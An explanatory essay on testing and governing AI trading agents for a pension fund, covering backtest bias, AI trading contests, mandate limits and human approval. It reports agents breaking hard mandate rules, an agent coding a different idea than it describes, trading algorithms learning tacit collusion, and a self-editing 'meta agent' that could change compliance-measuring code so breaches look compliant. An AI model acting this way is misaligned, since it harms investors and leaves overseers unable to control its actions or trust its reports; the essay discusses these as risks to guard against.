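Researchers have tried several ways to stop models from recalling outcomes they have memorised. Hiding company names removes some clues, but Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither this nor telling the model to ignore later events stopped the recall. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) weakens the influence of memorised outcomes while the model generates its answer. Across eleven models, this raised the correlation between their rankings before and after the cutoff from 0.78 to 0.85. That helps with choosing among models, but it doesn't make a backtest a reliable estimate of profit. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses the more expensive method of training a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. Those models are less contaminated by later information, but a result for one of them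 doesn't apply to the commercial model that a fund plans to use.

Having the test period in its training data doesn't guarantee that a model will do well in a backtest either. Li, Kim and colleagues retested FinMem, a trading agent whose developers had reported a gain of 62 percent on Tesla shares over six months. With GPT-4o the gain was 5 percent, and with a smaller version of the model it was 20 percent. Holding Tesla would have lost 20 percent. In tests covering two decades and more than a hundred companies, the advantages reported for such agents shrank sharply or vanished. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and took heavy losses in falling ones. These poor results are more damaging because most of those years were in the models' training data.

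A language model's clean record therefore begins at its training cutoff. If the pension fund's agent runs on a model with a January 2026 cutoff, it has about nine months of usable history by October. When the supplier replaces the model, the record restarts at the new model's cutoff. A firm can ask the model to write fixed trading rules instead of trading, and then backtest the rules. This prevents the model from recalling particular dates, but a model trained on accounts of how well technology shares did in the 2010s may still write rules that favour them.

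### From imaginary money to real money

Paper trading avoids the memory problem because the outcomes don't exist yet. It also exposes ordinary faults, such as a price feed that stops updating or an agent that counts the same cash twice. But the market doesn't react to simulated trades. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), for example, assumes that its agents' trades have almost no effect on prices, and it doesn't model how orders get filled. The assumption is fair for a small order in Apple or Nvidia but poor for 50,000 shares of a machinery maker.

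A small live allocation replaces the assumption with measurements, but only for small orders. If the pension fund gives the agent $5 million to spread evenly over forty companies, the agent will buy $125,000 of the machinery maker, or 3,125 shares at $40. The full purchase is sixteen times as large. Traders often estimate that an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so the full order would move the price about four times as far. If the small order cost 0.02 percent, or $25, the full one would cost about 0.08 percent, or $1,600.

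This is why firms increase the money a system manages in steps. The fund might go from $5 million to $20 million and then to $50 million, with loss limits in place, comparing actual costs with forecast costs each time. It should not add money just because the last quarter's returns were good, since a quarter's returns are mostly luck. A fund that does so will tend to give a system the most money just after its luckiest period.

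### How many years of returns it takes

The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate, divided by the yearly volatility of returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 5 percent a year on average, with volatility of 10 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

The more years of returns there are, the less luck affects the average. The standard error, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. Dividing the average return by its standard error gives the t-statistic. For a strategy with Sharpe ratio *S* after *T* years,

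*t* = *S* × √*T*

A strategy with no skill has only about a 2 percent chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, and researchers commonly treat 2 as the lowest value worth taking seriously. Setting *t* to 2 and solving for *T* gives the number of years a strategy needs:

*T* = (2 / *S*)²

| Sharpe ratio | Years to reach a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

The formula assumes that the strategy stays equally good throughout and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. Even then it is optimistic, because a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 will have a t-statistic of 2 only on average after 16 years, and about half of such strategies will fall short. The fund would need about 32 years for an 80 percent chance of passing. Recording returns daily instead of yearly doesn't help, because daily returns are noisier relative to their size.

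A system that picks shares should be compared with an index fund, not with the risk-free rate, because otherwise it gets credit for a rising market. Suppose its forty companies beat the index by an average of 2 percent a year, and the gap has a volatility of 5 percent. The ratio is then 0.4, and the wait is 25 years. For the trustees' move from bonds to shares, suppose shares beat bonds by an average of 4 percent a year, and the gap has a volatility of 16 percent. The ratio is then 0.25, and the wait is 64 years.

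Execution is different because the fund gets a new result with every order. Suppose a new algorithm saves an average of 0.01 percent per order, or $200 on a $2 million purchase, and results vary by 0.10 percent from one order to the next. The same reasoning gives (2 × 0.10 / 0.01)², or 400 orders. A manager that trades for several clients might place that many in a few weeks.

These numbers affect when the committee can relax approval. Suppose it plans to let the agent buy shares alone if the agent beats the index over a two-year trial. A good agent, with a true ratio of 0.5 against the index, would still fail about one time in four, and an agent with no skill would pass about half the time, before costs. Extending the trial to sixteen years would help, but no supplier will keep the same model running for that long.

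### The best of a hundred strategies

The calculations so far assume that the firm tests one strategy. That is no longer realistic, because AI can produce a hundred in a day, according to Don Cody. Suppose a researcher tests a hundred strategies, none with any skill, and shows the trustees only the best.

Each strategy's t-statistic is then a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. A single draw has about a 99.3 percent chance of staying below 2.46, but the chance that all hundred do is 0.993 to the power of 100, or about one half. The best strategy therefore scores above 2.46 in about half of all such searches, and its average score is about 2.5. On a four-year backtest, a t-statistic of 2.5 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.25, which most investors would be very happy with. This calculation assumes that the strategies are independent. The best of a hundred variations on one idea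 would score lower, but still well above what a single test would give.

One response is to demand a higher statistical threshold. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, which looks like sponsored content, cites a well-known 2016 argument by Harvey, Liu and Zhu that a newly discovered pattern in returns should have a t-statistic of at least 3 instead of 2. Whatever the threshold, the trustees need to know how many strategies the manager tried, including those an agent tried and discarded by itself, because a backtest is weak evidence without that count.

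The other response is to test the winner on new data. If the winner was only lucky, its expected t-statistic there is zero. Paper trading after a backtest is useful for this reason, provided that the manager names the strategy beforehand. If all hundred strategies go into paper trading and the trustees again see only the best, luck can again explain the result.

### An AI analyst let loose on the past

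*An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes an "AI analyst" built by Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh and Chanseok Lee of Stanford and Miao Liu of Boston College. It adjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 actively managed US share funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020. The funds' own managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it outperformed 93 percent of the managers.

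The system was a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used 170 variables, all from public sources, and relied mostly on simple ones such as company size and trading volume. LeCompte notes in *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* that the researchers retrained it each year on the data available up to then, so it could not use later prices. Each quarter it replaced shares it predicted would do badly with similar ones it predicted would do better, or with an index fund. The researchers then reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings and started again.

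The result deserves attention because the design avoids the most obvious forms of look-ahead bias and the team spent a year searching for a mistake. But the system tested differs in several ways from one that a trustee could use.

Trading costs are one difficulty. The AI analyst changed roughly half of its holdings every quarter. For a $1 billion fund, that means selling $500 million of shares and buying $500 million of others. If trading costs 0.1 percent of the value traded, the fund pays $1 million a quarter. At 1 percent, which is conceivable for large orders in small companies, it pays $10 million. Capacity is a related difficulty, because an average weighted by dollars gives the most weight to the biggest funds, whose orders would move prices most.

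The choice of tools benefited from hindsight, because nobody had a modern random forest in 1990 and the researchers knew from later work that such methods suit this kind of data. The simulated fund also had no competitors with the same tool, and Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. DeHaan makes the same point in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager that crushed 93%* (McKenna, 2025) and calls the study a thought experiment. It was designed to estimate what it costs investors to process public information, and it does that better than it forecasts what an AI fund would earn today.

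McKenna reports that when the researchers let the AI analyst choose a whole portfolio, it put an average of 42 percent into index funds. Much of its success came from dropping weak holdings and reducing risk. A pension fund can partly copy this without AI by holding more of the index.

### Language models trading in public

The AI analyst was a type of statistical model that investment firms have used for years. Language models trading on their own have done much worse so far, although the evidence covers weeks rather than decades.

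In late 2025, the startup Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six AI models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for just over two weeks. The money was real, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four ended with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six lost about 30 percent of their starting money. Datawallet reported DeepSeek in the lead partway through with a gain of 46 percent, but it finished with a gain of about 5 percent.

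Nof1 then moved to US technology shares, running eight models in four two-week contests. Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The winner, xAI's Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests and gained 12 percent on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models had only two profitable results out of 28. The four contests seem to have covered the same two weeks, so one good position could have made Grok profitable in all of them.

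The models also behaved very differently under the same instructions. In one contest Grok made 158 trades and Qwen 1,418. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said the models mistime their trades, choose the wrong sizes and buy and sell too often. He sells tools for building trading agents, so he stands to gain if people believe a model needs a lot of surrounding software to succeed.

From August to October 2025, Yu and colleagues had 21 models divide imaginary money among fifteen large US companies and cash for 50 trading days. Every model made money, with gains of between 1.8 and 6.3 percent. This proves little, because the models could only buy shares and the US market was rising. Their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.6 to 2.6, but over 50 days the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, which is larger than the gap between the best model and the worst. The same models also bet on Polymarket,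 a site where people trade contracts on events such as elections and interest-rate decisions. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and GPT-4.1, which had the best return in shares, lost 34 percent.

To test whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the results as if each decision had taken effect some days late. On Polymarket the delay reduced returns by about 2 percent, which suggests that the agents were using current information. In shares, a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03 percent. The researchers conclude that the agents don't act at random, but their figures for shares would fit equally well if the agents had no useful sense of timing.

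The spread was similarly wide in currency markets. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models started with $100,000 each and traded on live prices for six weeks from April 2026. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9 percent to a loss of 15.1 percent, and the school warned against treating them as a measure of long-term ability. *AI-Trader* (2025), a benchmark covering US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, also found poor returns and weak risk management in most agents.

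A blog called Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, followed 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, as expected when several models compete, but the median model made money in only two. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain so many losses, since frequent trading and heavy borrowing reliably cost money. The losses are good evidence against giving one of these models a brokerage account and no other support, but much weaker evidence about a well-built system inside an investment firm, with better data, cheaper trading and strict limits. Developers have released newer models since these contests, and nobody has shown whether they trade better.

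### Funds with longer records

Few of the funds that put AI in charge have lasted long enough to be judged on their records. HIAI, the fund whose sponsor says an agent makes its decisions, has existed only since the summer of 2026. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which opened in 2017 and chose US shares with the help of IBM's Watson system, trailed the S&P 500 over its first five years. Most funds run by people also trail the index, so this result doesn't distinguish the AI from human managers.

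The funds that outsiders can observe may not be typical. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he follows has shown a lasting edge, according to ThinkAdvisor. He also expects anyone who finds such an edge to keep quiet about it. That secrecy would make the public record understate how well AI trading performs. The closure of failed funds would bias the record in the other direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

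Hedge funds allow a broader comparison, since many have followed fixed rules for decades. *Man vs. Machine* (2017), by Campbell Harvey and colleagues, compared systematic hedge funds, which trade by rules with little daily intervention, with discretionary ones, where people make the decisions. From 1996 to 2014, the two groups performed about equally well after adjustment for volatility and exposure to common sources of return. Several of the researchers worked for Man Group, which sells systematic funds. Because people designed the rules that systematic funds follow, the study supports trusting well-tested rules as much as a manager's daily judgement, but its results don't apply to an agent that chooses its own steps.

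### What results can validate, and what they can't

A fund can use results to test whether to trust a system with a decision if the decision comes up often, the outcome is known soon and there is a fair alternative for comparison. Trade execution meets all three conditions. A manager can randomly send half of its orders through the new algorithm and half through the old one, and know within weeks which is cheaper. If the new one is cheaper, it is reasonable to relax human approval, at least for orders of the size and type tested.

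Forecasts of company profits can be tested quickly. If the agent forecasts whether each of 2,000 companies will beat analysts' estimates, one quarter gives 2,000 results, and about 1,100 are enough to tell 53 percent accuracy from a coin toss. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models, tests ten models in this way. Its best result, for ChatGPT in the last quarter of 2025, was 68 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor. But companies beat analysts' estimates more often than not, so a fund would need to compare the agent with a rule that always predicts a beat, rather than with a coin toss. Even a correct profit forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it, so good forecasts alone don't justify letting the agent buy shares.

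In share selection and strategic asset allocation, returns arrive too slowly to judge the system by, so the fund has to examine how the system reaches its decisions. The fund can do much of this examination quickly.

One useful test is to change the evidence and check whether the system's answer changes. Li, Zeng and colleagues altered or removed news, prices and company figures for ten well-known companies, and between 69 and 82 percent of the five agents' predictions stayed the same. Some of those changes may not have warranted a new prediction, but rates that high suggest that the predictions depended little on the inputs. The pension fund's staff could give its agent the machinery maker's accounts with the profit growth changed to a decline. If the agent still recommends buying $2 million of shares for the same reasons, the staff will have learned more about whether to trust it than they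 would from a year of returns. They can also submit the same unaltered file twenty times. If the agent recommends buying in eleven runs but not in the other nine, it isn't ready to decide alone.

Staff can test compliance with the mandate in the same way within days, by constructing several hundred cases in which the tempting choice breaks a rule. If the agent gets through 300 cases without a breach, the fund can be about 95 percent confident that the true breach rate in cases of that kind is below 1 percent.

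Firms also review the work behind a strategy. According to Republic World, the hedge fund firm Man Group logs every assumption and step in its AI research system. An investment committee judges the economic reasoning, technical staff check the code separately, and the system's ideas must meet the same statistical standard as those of the firm's researchers. The firm has found that an agent sometimes describes one idea and then programs a slightly different one, an error people would miss if they read only the description.

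Checking how an agent reaches a decision can't show that the decision is right. An agent could treat the evidence consistently, obey every limit, give sensible reasons for holding 60 percent in shares, and still be wrong about the next ten years, as could the trustees. If an agent passes these checks, the fund has good reason to let it gather evidence and draft an allocation proposal with less supervision, but no comparable reason to let it change the allocation by itself, even after a few years of good returns.

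## Writing the mandate a system must follow

An investment committee that approves each purchase can examine the facts about that company first, but a trustee who writes a rule is deciding about all the system's future purchases, mostly without knowing what they will be. The 2 percent cap applies to the machinery maker, the other thirty-nine companies and thousands that nobody at the fund has heard of. Such a rule leaves people with much less to review, but a mistake in it affects every decision the system makes.

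Trustees have usually written investment policy statements for professional managers, who use their experience to handle cases the statement doesn't cover and call the client when a clause is unclear. An automated system may handle the same cases without alerting anyone.

### An allocation process run by agents

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which people write the policy statement and agents do nearly everything else. Its 44 agents carry out a whole strategic asset allocation in minutes, and an investment committee then discusses and ratifies the result.

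One agent first classifies the economy as expanding, late in its cycle, in recession or recovering. Other agents then estimate the return and volatility of 18 asset classes. For shares, they calculate the expected return by several methods, and a language model picks one result or blends them. Its answer must lie between the lowest and highest estimates, but these can be far apart. For US growth shares in March 2026, the published estimates ran from 3.2 to 13.3 percent. An automatic blend gave 8.2 percent, which the model cut to 6.2 percent because the shares looked expensive.

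Another agent estimates how the asset classes move together, and 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method. Nineteen use standard methods, such as giving every asset class the same weight. The twentieth searches the research literature for a method the others don't use. The last builds a portfolio as different as possible from the rest while meeting a minimum Sharpe ratio.

An agent acting as chief risk officer then reports on each portfolio and checks it against the policy statement. Each of the 21 agents reviews two of the others' portfolios, gives one to five points to each of its five favourites, and deducts two points from the one it considers worst. These votes make up 40 percent of a portfolio's score, and measures such as its simulated Sharpe ratio make up the rest. The agents that proposed the top five portfolios revise them. Finally, an agent acting as chief investment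 officer combines the portfolios into one and writes a memo to the board.

The vote had little influence on the final mix in March 2026. The agents ranked the maximum diversification method first, but the chief investment officer agent gave it a weight of only 3.1 percent and gave the largest weight, 11.1 percent, to the method ranked 19th. Ang and colleagues defend this by saying that the vote is meant to screen proposals and bring out disagreement, while the final mix favours portfolios close to the average of all 21. The design is reasonable, but trustees shouldn't treat the vote as 21 independent opinions. Agents that share a language model may also share its errors, which Ang and colleagues warn could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". They suggest using models from several suppliers.

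The recommended portfolio held 44.9 percent in shares, 41.7 percent in bonds, 8.1 percent in cash and the rest in gold, commodities and property. It had an expected return of 6.9 percent and an expected volatility of 7.5 percent. If it had kept the same weights from 1996 to 2026, its largest fall from peak to trough would have been 25.6 percent, against 34.3 percent for a portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds.

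Ang and colleagues stress that this is one run of the system, not a backtest. Another run may give a different answer, and the system's language models have already learned what happened in those years. They also attribute the smaller fall largely to holding fewer shares. The example shows that such a process can run and leave a readable record, but not that it invests well. All three men co-founded Altbridge, where Azimbayev is chief executive and Kim is chief technology officer, and Ang also co-founded Tau Balance. They presumably stand to gain if institutions adopt systems like this one. Their techniques for limiting look-ahead bias are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them.

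Their policy statement contains two hard limits. The system must keep to the 18 asset classes, and its tracking error (the volatility of the gap between its return and the 60/40 benchmark's) may not exceed 6 percent. The targets for return, volatility (8 to 12 percent) and maximum fall (25 percent) are soft. The system may miss them if it reports this to the board, and in March it missed the targets for volatility and maximum fall.

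A tracking error limit of 6 percent allows large shifts between shares and bonds. If the gap between their returns has a volatility of 16 percent, as in the earlier example, moving 10 percent of the portfolio from one to the other adds 1.6 percentage points of tracking error. The limit would therefore allow anything from 22.5 to 97.5 percent in shares. The volatility band would flag the upper end of that range but couldn't block it. Most of the protection comes from the committee's review of the memo, so trustees who dropped that review but kept the same policy statement would have little control over the split between shares and bonds, which is their most important decision.

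### Levels of human control

Ang and colleagues borrow a scale from research on aircraft and drones to describe how the human role changes. *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2020) classifies a system by how detailed a person's instructions to it have to be. The investment examples for augmented and mission-capable control in the table below are invented.

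| Level | What a drone operator does | What a person deciding the allocation does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Moves each control surface with joysticks | Chooses the forecasts and weights |
| Augmented | Steers, while software moves the surfaces | Chooses how much risk to take in shares, while software calculates the weights |
| Parametric | Sets height and speed for an autopilot | Chooses which methods run and the bounds on their settings |
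| Goal-oriented | Names a destination during the flight | Writes the policy statement, while agents choose the weights |
| Mission-capable | Sets the mission before take-off | Writes the policy statement once, while the system sets its own interim goals |

The most detailed instruction determines the level of control. A driver who switches on cruise control but still steers has direct control of the car. The pension fund's level varies by decision. Its trustees decide to hold 60 percent in shares themselves, which is direct control. Its trader gives the execution algorithm a price limit and a finishing time, which is parametric control. For share selection, the agent receives only a strategy, but the committee still approves each named purchase, so the fund keeps direct control. If the committee let the agent buy within written limits, selection would become goal-oriented without any change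 to the software.

Ang and colleagues say this movement up the scale elevates the human role. Johnson and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that less detailed control demands less attention and mental effort. The operator also knows less about what the system is doing. In their sample, no vehicle carrying people went beyond parametric control.

### Turning vague clauses into limits

Suppose the pension fund's policy statement also asks for "moderate risk", "prudent" investment and a "long term" outlook, and the trustees now want to let the agent act within it. They have to turn these words into testable objectives, limits the agent may never cross, and thresholds above which it must ask a person for approval.

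If trustees don't define the terms in their mandate, somebody else's definitions may apply. *OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing portfolio agents, converts the word "balanced" into a limit of 10 percent per company. An agent that read "moderate" in the same way could put five times the trustees' cap into one company. *OpenPM* also uses a language model to turn free text into limits. If the text is contradictory or the model's confidence is low, *OpenPM* flags the mandate and applies the balanced setting. A pension fund should instead send a contradictory mandate back to the people who wrote it.

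The trustees' translation might look like this:

| Clause | Testable objective | Hard limit | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | Expected volatility of 8 to 12 percent | 50 to 70 percent in shares | Changing any asset class by more than 1 percentage point |
| Prudent | Ability to sell 90 percent of the portfolio within five days | No borrowing; at most 2 percent in one company | Buying more than $5 million of one company, or any new type of asset |
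| Long term | 3 percent a year above inflation over ten years | Sales of at most 20 percent of the portfolio a year, except to pay pensions | Selling more than 5 percent in a month |

The two versions permit very different things:

| Agent's proposal | Under the vague words and the existing limits | Under the new limits |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $2 million of the machinery maker | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
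| Buy $15 million of it | Goes ahead, since it is below the 2 percent cap | Waits for the committee |
| Raise shares from 60 to 68 percent | Goes ahead if the agent considers 68 percent moderate | Waits for the trustees |
| Raise shares to 75 percent | Goes ahead if the agent considers 75 percent moderate | Blocked |
| Replace half the shares every quarter | Goes ahead if the agent expects a better ten-year return | Blocked in the first quarter |

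Volatility may seem the obvious hard limit for risk, but it works badly as one. With a fraction *w* of the portfolio in shares and *b* in bonds, and the rest in cash, the portfolio's volatility σ is given by

σ² = (*w*σₛ)² + (*b*σ_b)² + 2ρ(*w*σₛ)(*b*σ_b)

where σₛ and σ_b are the volatilities of shares and bonds, and ρ is the correlation between them. If shares have a volatility of 16 percent, bonds 6 percent and the correlation is 0.2, then 60 percent in shares and 35 percent in bonds gives 10.2 percent, near the middle of the band. In a calm period, the estimate for shares might drop to 12 percent. The agent could then hold 95 percent in shares and report a volatility of 11.4 percent. In a crisis the estimate might jump to 30 percent, and the agent would have to cut shares to about 36 percent to comply, selling almost a quarter of the portfolio after prices had fallen. A volatility limit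 is therefore loosest before a crash and forces sales after it. Limits on the proportion in shares don't have this problem.

Every hard limit also needs an instruction for breaches that occur without a trade. If a fund caps each company at 2 percent of the portfolio and the shares of a company at 1.9 percent rise 10 percent, the fund is over its cap. The mandate must state whether the agent has to sell at once, sell within a set period, or only stop buying.

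The ten-year objective needs an earlier check. The trustees might order a review if the chosen shares trail the index by 10 percentage points over three years. With the 5 percent volatility assumed earlier, a system that merely matches the index on average would trigger that review about one time in eight, so a bad result should lead to questions rather than automatic dismissal.

Some approval thresholds depend on the system's confidence instead of the size of the trade. Asia Asset Management's *Governed autonomy* (2025) gives the example of a credit system that reports 80 percent confidence but is right only 65 percent of the time. To be right 90 percent of the time, it must refer every decision below 92 percent confidence to a person. A fund can calculate such a threshold for forecasts of company profits but not for strategic asset allocation, where thresholds have to depend on the size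 and type of the change. The next section covers whether people use their approval well.

Written rules can never fully define "prudent." An agent could satisfy every limit in the table and still buy forty companies that all depend on the same customer. Trustees can find some of these gaps by giving each committee member the same ten invented proposals and asking for separate decisions. Where the members disagree, the agent would have no clear instruction to follow.

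### Making the limits binding

An agent can break a limit even when it is written into its instructions. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) gave five language models ranked rules for about 30 days of paper trading and used a program to check their decisions. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the hard rules was only 68 percent. Returns alone would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.7 percent, while their combined scores for following hard and soft rules were 0.63 and 0.85, respectively.

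Developers can also train a system to follow its mandate. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) did this with six rules. The system broke the mandate on 4.8 percent of the days it had not seen in training, compared with 96 to 98 percent for systems trained without the rules. That rate still amounts to about twelve trading days a year. Following the mandate also held back returns when the market changed, because it required a minimum holding of bonds, so trustees need to review even limits that work as intended.

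Stopping the remaining breaches requires a separate program between the agent and the market. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) lets a language model propose an allocation, checks it against numerical limits and, if it breaches them, replaces it with the nearest allocation that complies. This removed every breach from the final allocations. For a pension fund, blocking such a proposal may be better than repairing it. With repair, an agent that kept proposing 95 percent in shares would always end up with 70 percent, and the trustees might never learn that something was wrong with the agent.

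Even the checking program needs a precisely worded mandate. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can monitor mandates, notes that different mandates use different names for the same limit on position size. The mandate also has to specify which accounts to add together and whether a holding in an index fund counts towards the cap on each company in the fund.

### Goals and inputs that produce the wrong trade

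An agent can follow a clause exactly and still do something the clause's writers would have forbidden. For example, when inflation is 3 percent, the target of 3 percent above inflation requires a return of 6 percent. If shares are expected to return 7 percent and bonds 4 percent, the fund needs two-thirds of its portfolio in shares. If share prices then rise and the expected return on shares falls to 6.2 percent, the fund needs 91 percent in shares. An agent that treats the target as compulsory will buy more shares because their expected return has fallen. The trustees' limit of 70 percent prevents this, but the mandate should also require the agent to report when it can't reach the target within its limits.

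A limit on losses can go wrong in a similar way. An agent could keep reported losses small by buying private assets that are rarely revalued. Ang and colleagues prevent this by permitting only asset classes that the fund can hold through exchange-traded funds.

A person can also cause a trade without changing the mandate. Mondaq, a legal publisher, describes an executive who tells an agent to keep shares in her employer below 25 percent of her portfolio. The portfolio is worth £1 million, including £250,000 of these shares. She then moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent doesn't monitor. The shares now make up 31 percent of the holdings it monitors, so it sells. If the proceeds stay in the portfolio, it has to sell £50,000 of shares to get back to 25 percent.

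She may have needed the cash for something else. But if she knew the company was about to announce bad results and moved the money to trigger the sale, she may have used inside information without giving an order to sell. Mondaq points out that an old-fashioned trading formula has the same weakness. A vague instruction to manage the shares "prudently" would make it even harder to tell which input caused the sale.

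The pension fund is exposed to this too. If it holds $19 million of a company and someone moves $100 million into an account that the agent doesn't count, the holding rises from 1.9 to 2.1 percent and breaks the cap. The mandate should therefore name every account in the calculation. The fund should also log who changes the agent's inputs and require approval for any change that would by itself trigger a trade.

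### Algorithms told only to maximise profit

An objective can also harm people outside the fund. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth and the others don't. The informed traders were Q-learning programs, which keep an estimate of the profit from each possible action and update it from experience. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and earned more as a result.

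The gain comes from the effect of orders on prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) calculates the gain for a similar market with two informed traders. Each trader's order is a multiple of the gap between the asset's value and its average value. Under competition that multiple is 0.71. If both traders cut it to 0.53, prices move against them less and each earns an eighth more. But either could earn even more by raising its own multiple while the other stays at 0.53, so the restraint should not last.

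Dou and colleagues found two reasons why it didn't. When there was little random trading and prices were relatively inefficient, the programs learned to punish each other. They took a large price move as a sign that one of them had stopped cooperating, and responded with aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profit. In other conditions, the cause was a learning error the researchers call "artificial stupidity". A program tried a large order, lost money because of other people's random trades, and stopped placing large orders without learning that the loss was just bad luck.

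To tell these causes apart, Tran and Yu copied a running simulation, forced one trader to deviate from its strategy and watched how the other responded. In their trading market, the Q-learning programs had moved 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel, but the other trader didn't respond and deviating was profitable. Language models prompted only to maximise profit also rarely punished a rival.

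Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement or intent. His objection to the word "collusion" is fair, particularly where the cause is a learning error. The investors on the other side of the trades lose money whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. Better training can correct a program that wrongly avoids large orders, but a program that has learned to punish competitors needs different incentives.

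Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how often collusion happens in real markets. All their programs used the same algorithm with identical settings, but using different models may not reliably prevent collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that mixed groups of sellers weren't always less prone to collude than groups running one model.

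The pension fund is more likely to lose from such behaviour than to profit from it. When the fund moves $50 million into shares because its policy has changed, it resembles the uninformed traders who supplied the extra profit in the simulations. It should still avoid making profit the only goal of its own manager's algorithms. A clause forbidding agreements with competitors wouldn't help, because the programs in the simulations never made any agreement. The trustees could ask whether the supplier trains the same algorithm for competing firms, and require a test like Tran and Yu's before the algorithm trades.

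### Who approves changes to the system itself

A mandate may also need to govern how a system changes. Ang and colleagues describe a "meta agent" that rewrites the system's other agents. After each rebalancing, it compares their forecasts with actual returns over the past three years, looks for systematic errors, and edits their instructions and code. A person must approve changes above a materiality threshold, but the meta agent can make smaller ones without approval. It logs every change and may not edit the policy statement or the instructions for complying with it.

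Three years is a very short period for judging asset allocation. If the agents mark down expensive shares, as they did in March 2026, and those shares keep rising until 2029, the meta agent could conclude that the valuation methods have failed and reduce their weight just when shares are most expensive. Ang and colleagues accept that finding out whether the meta agent's changes help will take some time.

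The fund should define materiality by a change's effect on the portfolio, because a one-word edit can matter more than a hundred new lines of code. It could run the old and new versions on the same data several times, to allow for random variation, and require approval if the average weight of any asset class moves by more than 1 percentage point, or $10 million. It should compare each new version with the last one that a person approved. Otherwise, ten successive changes of 0.9 points could raise the weight of shares by 9 points without anyone's approval.

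The code that measures compliance needs the same protection as the policy statement. With the volatilities used above, a portfolio with 75 percent in shares and 20 percent in bonds has a volatility of 12.3 percent, which is outside the trustees' band. Suppose the meta agent switched to estimating volatility from three calm years, and the figure for shares fell to 12 percent. The portfolio's estimated volatility would then be 9.3 percent, and it would appear to comply even though neither the limit nor the portfolio had changed.

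Whoever set a part of the system should approve changes to it. The trustees should approve changes to objectives, limits, thresholds and the methods for measuring them. The manager's risk staff can approve material changes to forecasting methods and prompts, provided they didn't build the system and don't earn a bonus from its returns. They should also read a sample of the smaller changes. The meta agent shouldn't decide which changes are material, and its access rights should prevent it from opening protected files, because a prompt telling it to leave them alone can't guarantee that it will.

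A supplier can also change the system by updating its underlying language model, even if nobody at the fund edits a file. Ang and colleagues recommend using the same model version throughout each review cycle, retesting the agents on a standard set of cases, and saving the prompts, outputs and model name for every decision. The manager should treat a new model as a material change until those tests show otherwise.

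## Approving and overriding a system's decisions

Even under a well-written mandate, people have two jobs while a system is running. They approve or refuse the proposals that the mandate requires them to review, and they override the system when it starts to look wrong. Experiments suggest that people often trust a system too much when reviewing its proposals and lose trust too quickly when deciding whether to override it.

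### The cost of checking 400 proposals a day

Suppose the pension fund's manager uses its share-picking agent for several dozen clients, and the agent makes 400 proposals a day. A reviewer spends five minutes on each, long enough to check the main figures and read the argument for the trade. Reviewing all 400 would take about 33 hours of work a day, so the manager would need about five full-time reviewers.

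To decide whether this is worth paying for, the manager has to separate errors from bad luck. An error here means a fault that a reviewer could find on the day, such as a profit figure taken from the wrong year. A sound proposal that later loses money doesn't count. Approval pays when, for the average proposal,

*e* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *d* + *g*

On the left, *e* is the share of proposals that contain an error, *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through. On the right, *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *d* is the cost of delay, and *g* is the expected cost of refusing good trades.

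The following figures are invented. Twenty of the 400 proposals are for $2 million each, and the other 380 are for $50,000. One proposal in a hundred contains an error, which costs the client 2 percent of the trade, and reviewers catch half of these errors. A reviewer costs $120 an hour, or $10 per proposal. Delay costs 0.002 percent of the trade. Reviewers also refuse 2 percent of good proposals, and each refusal costs 0.2 percent of the trade.

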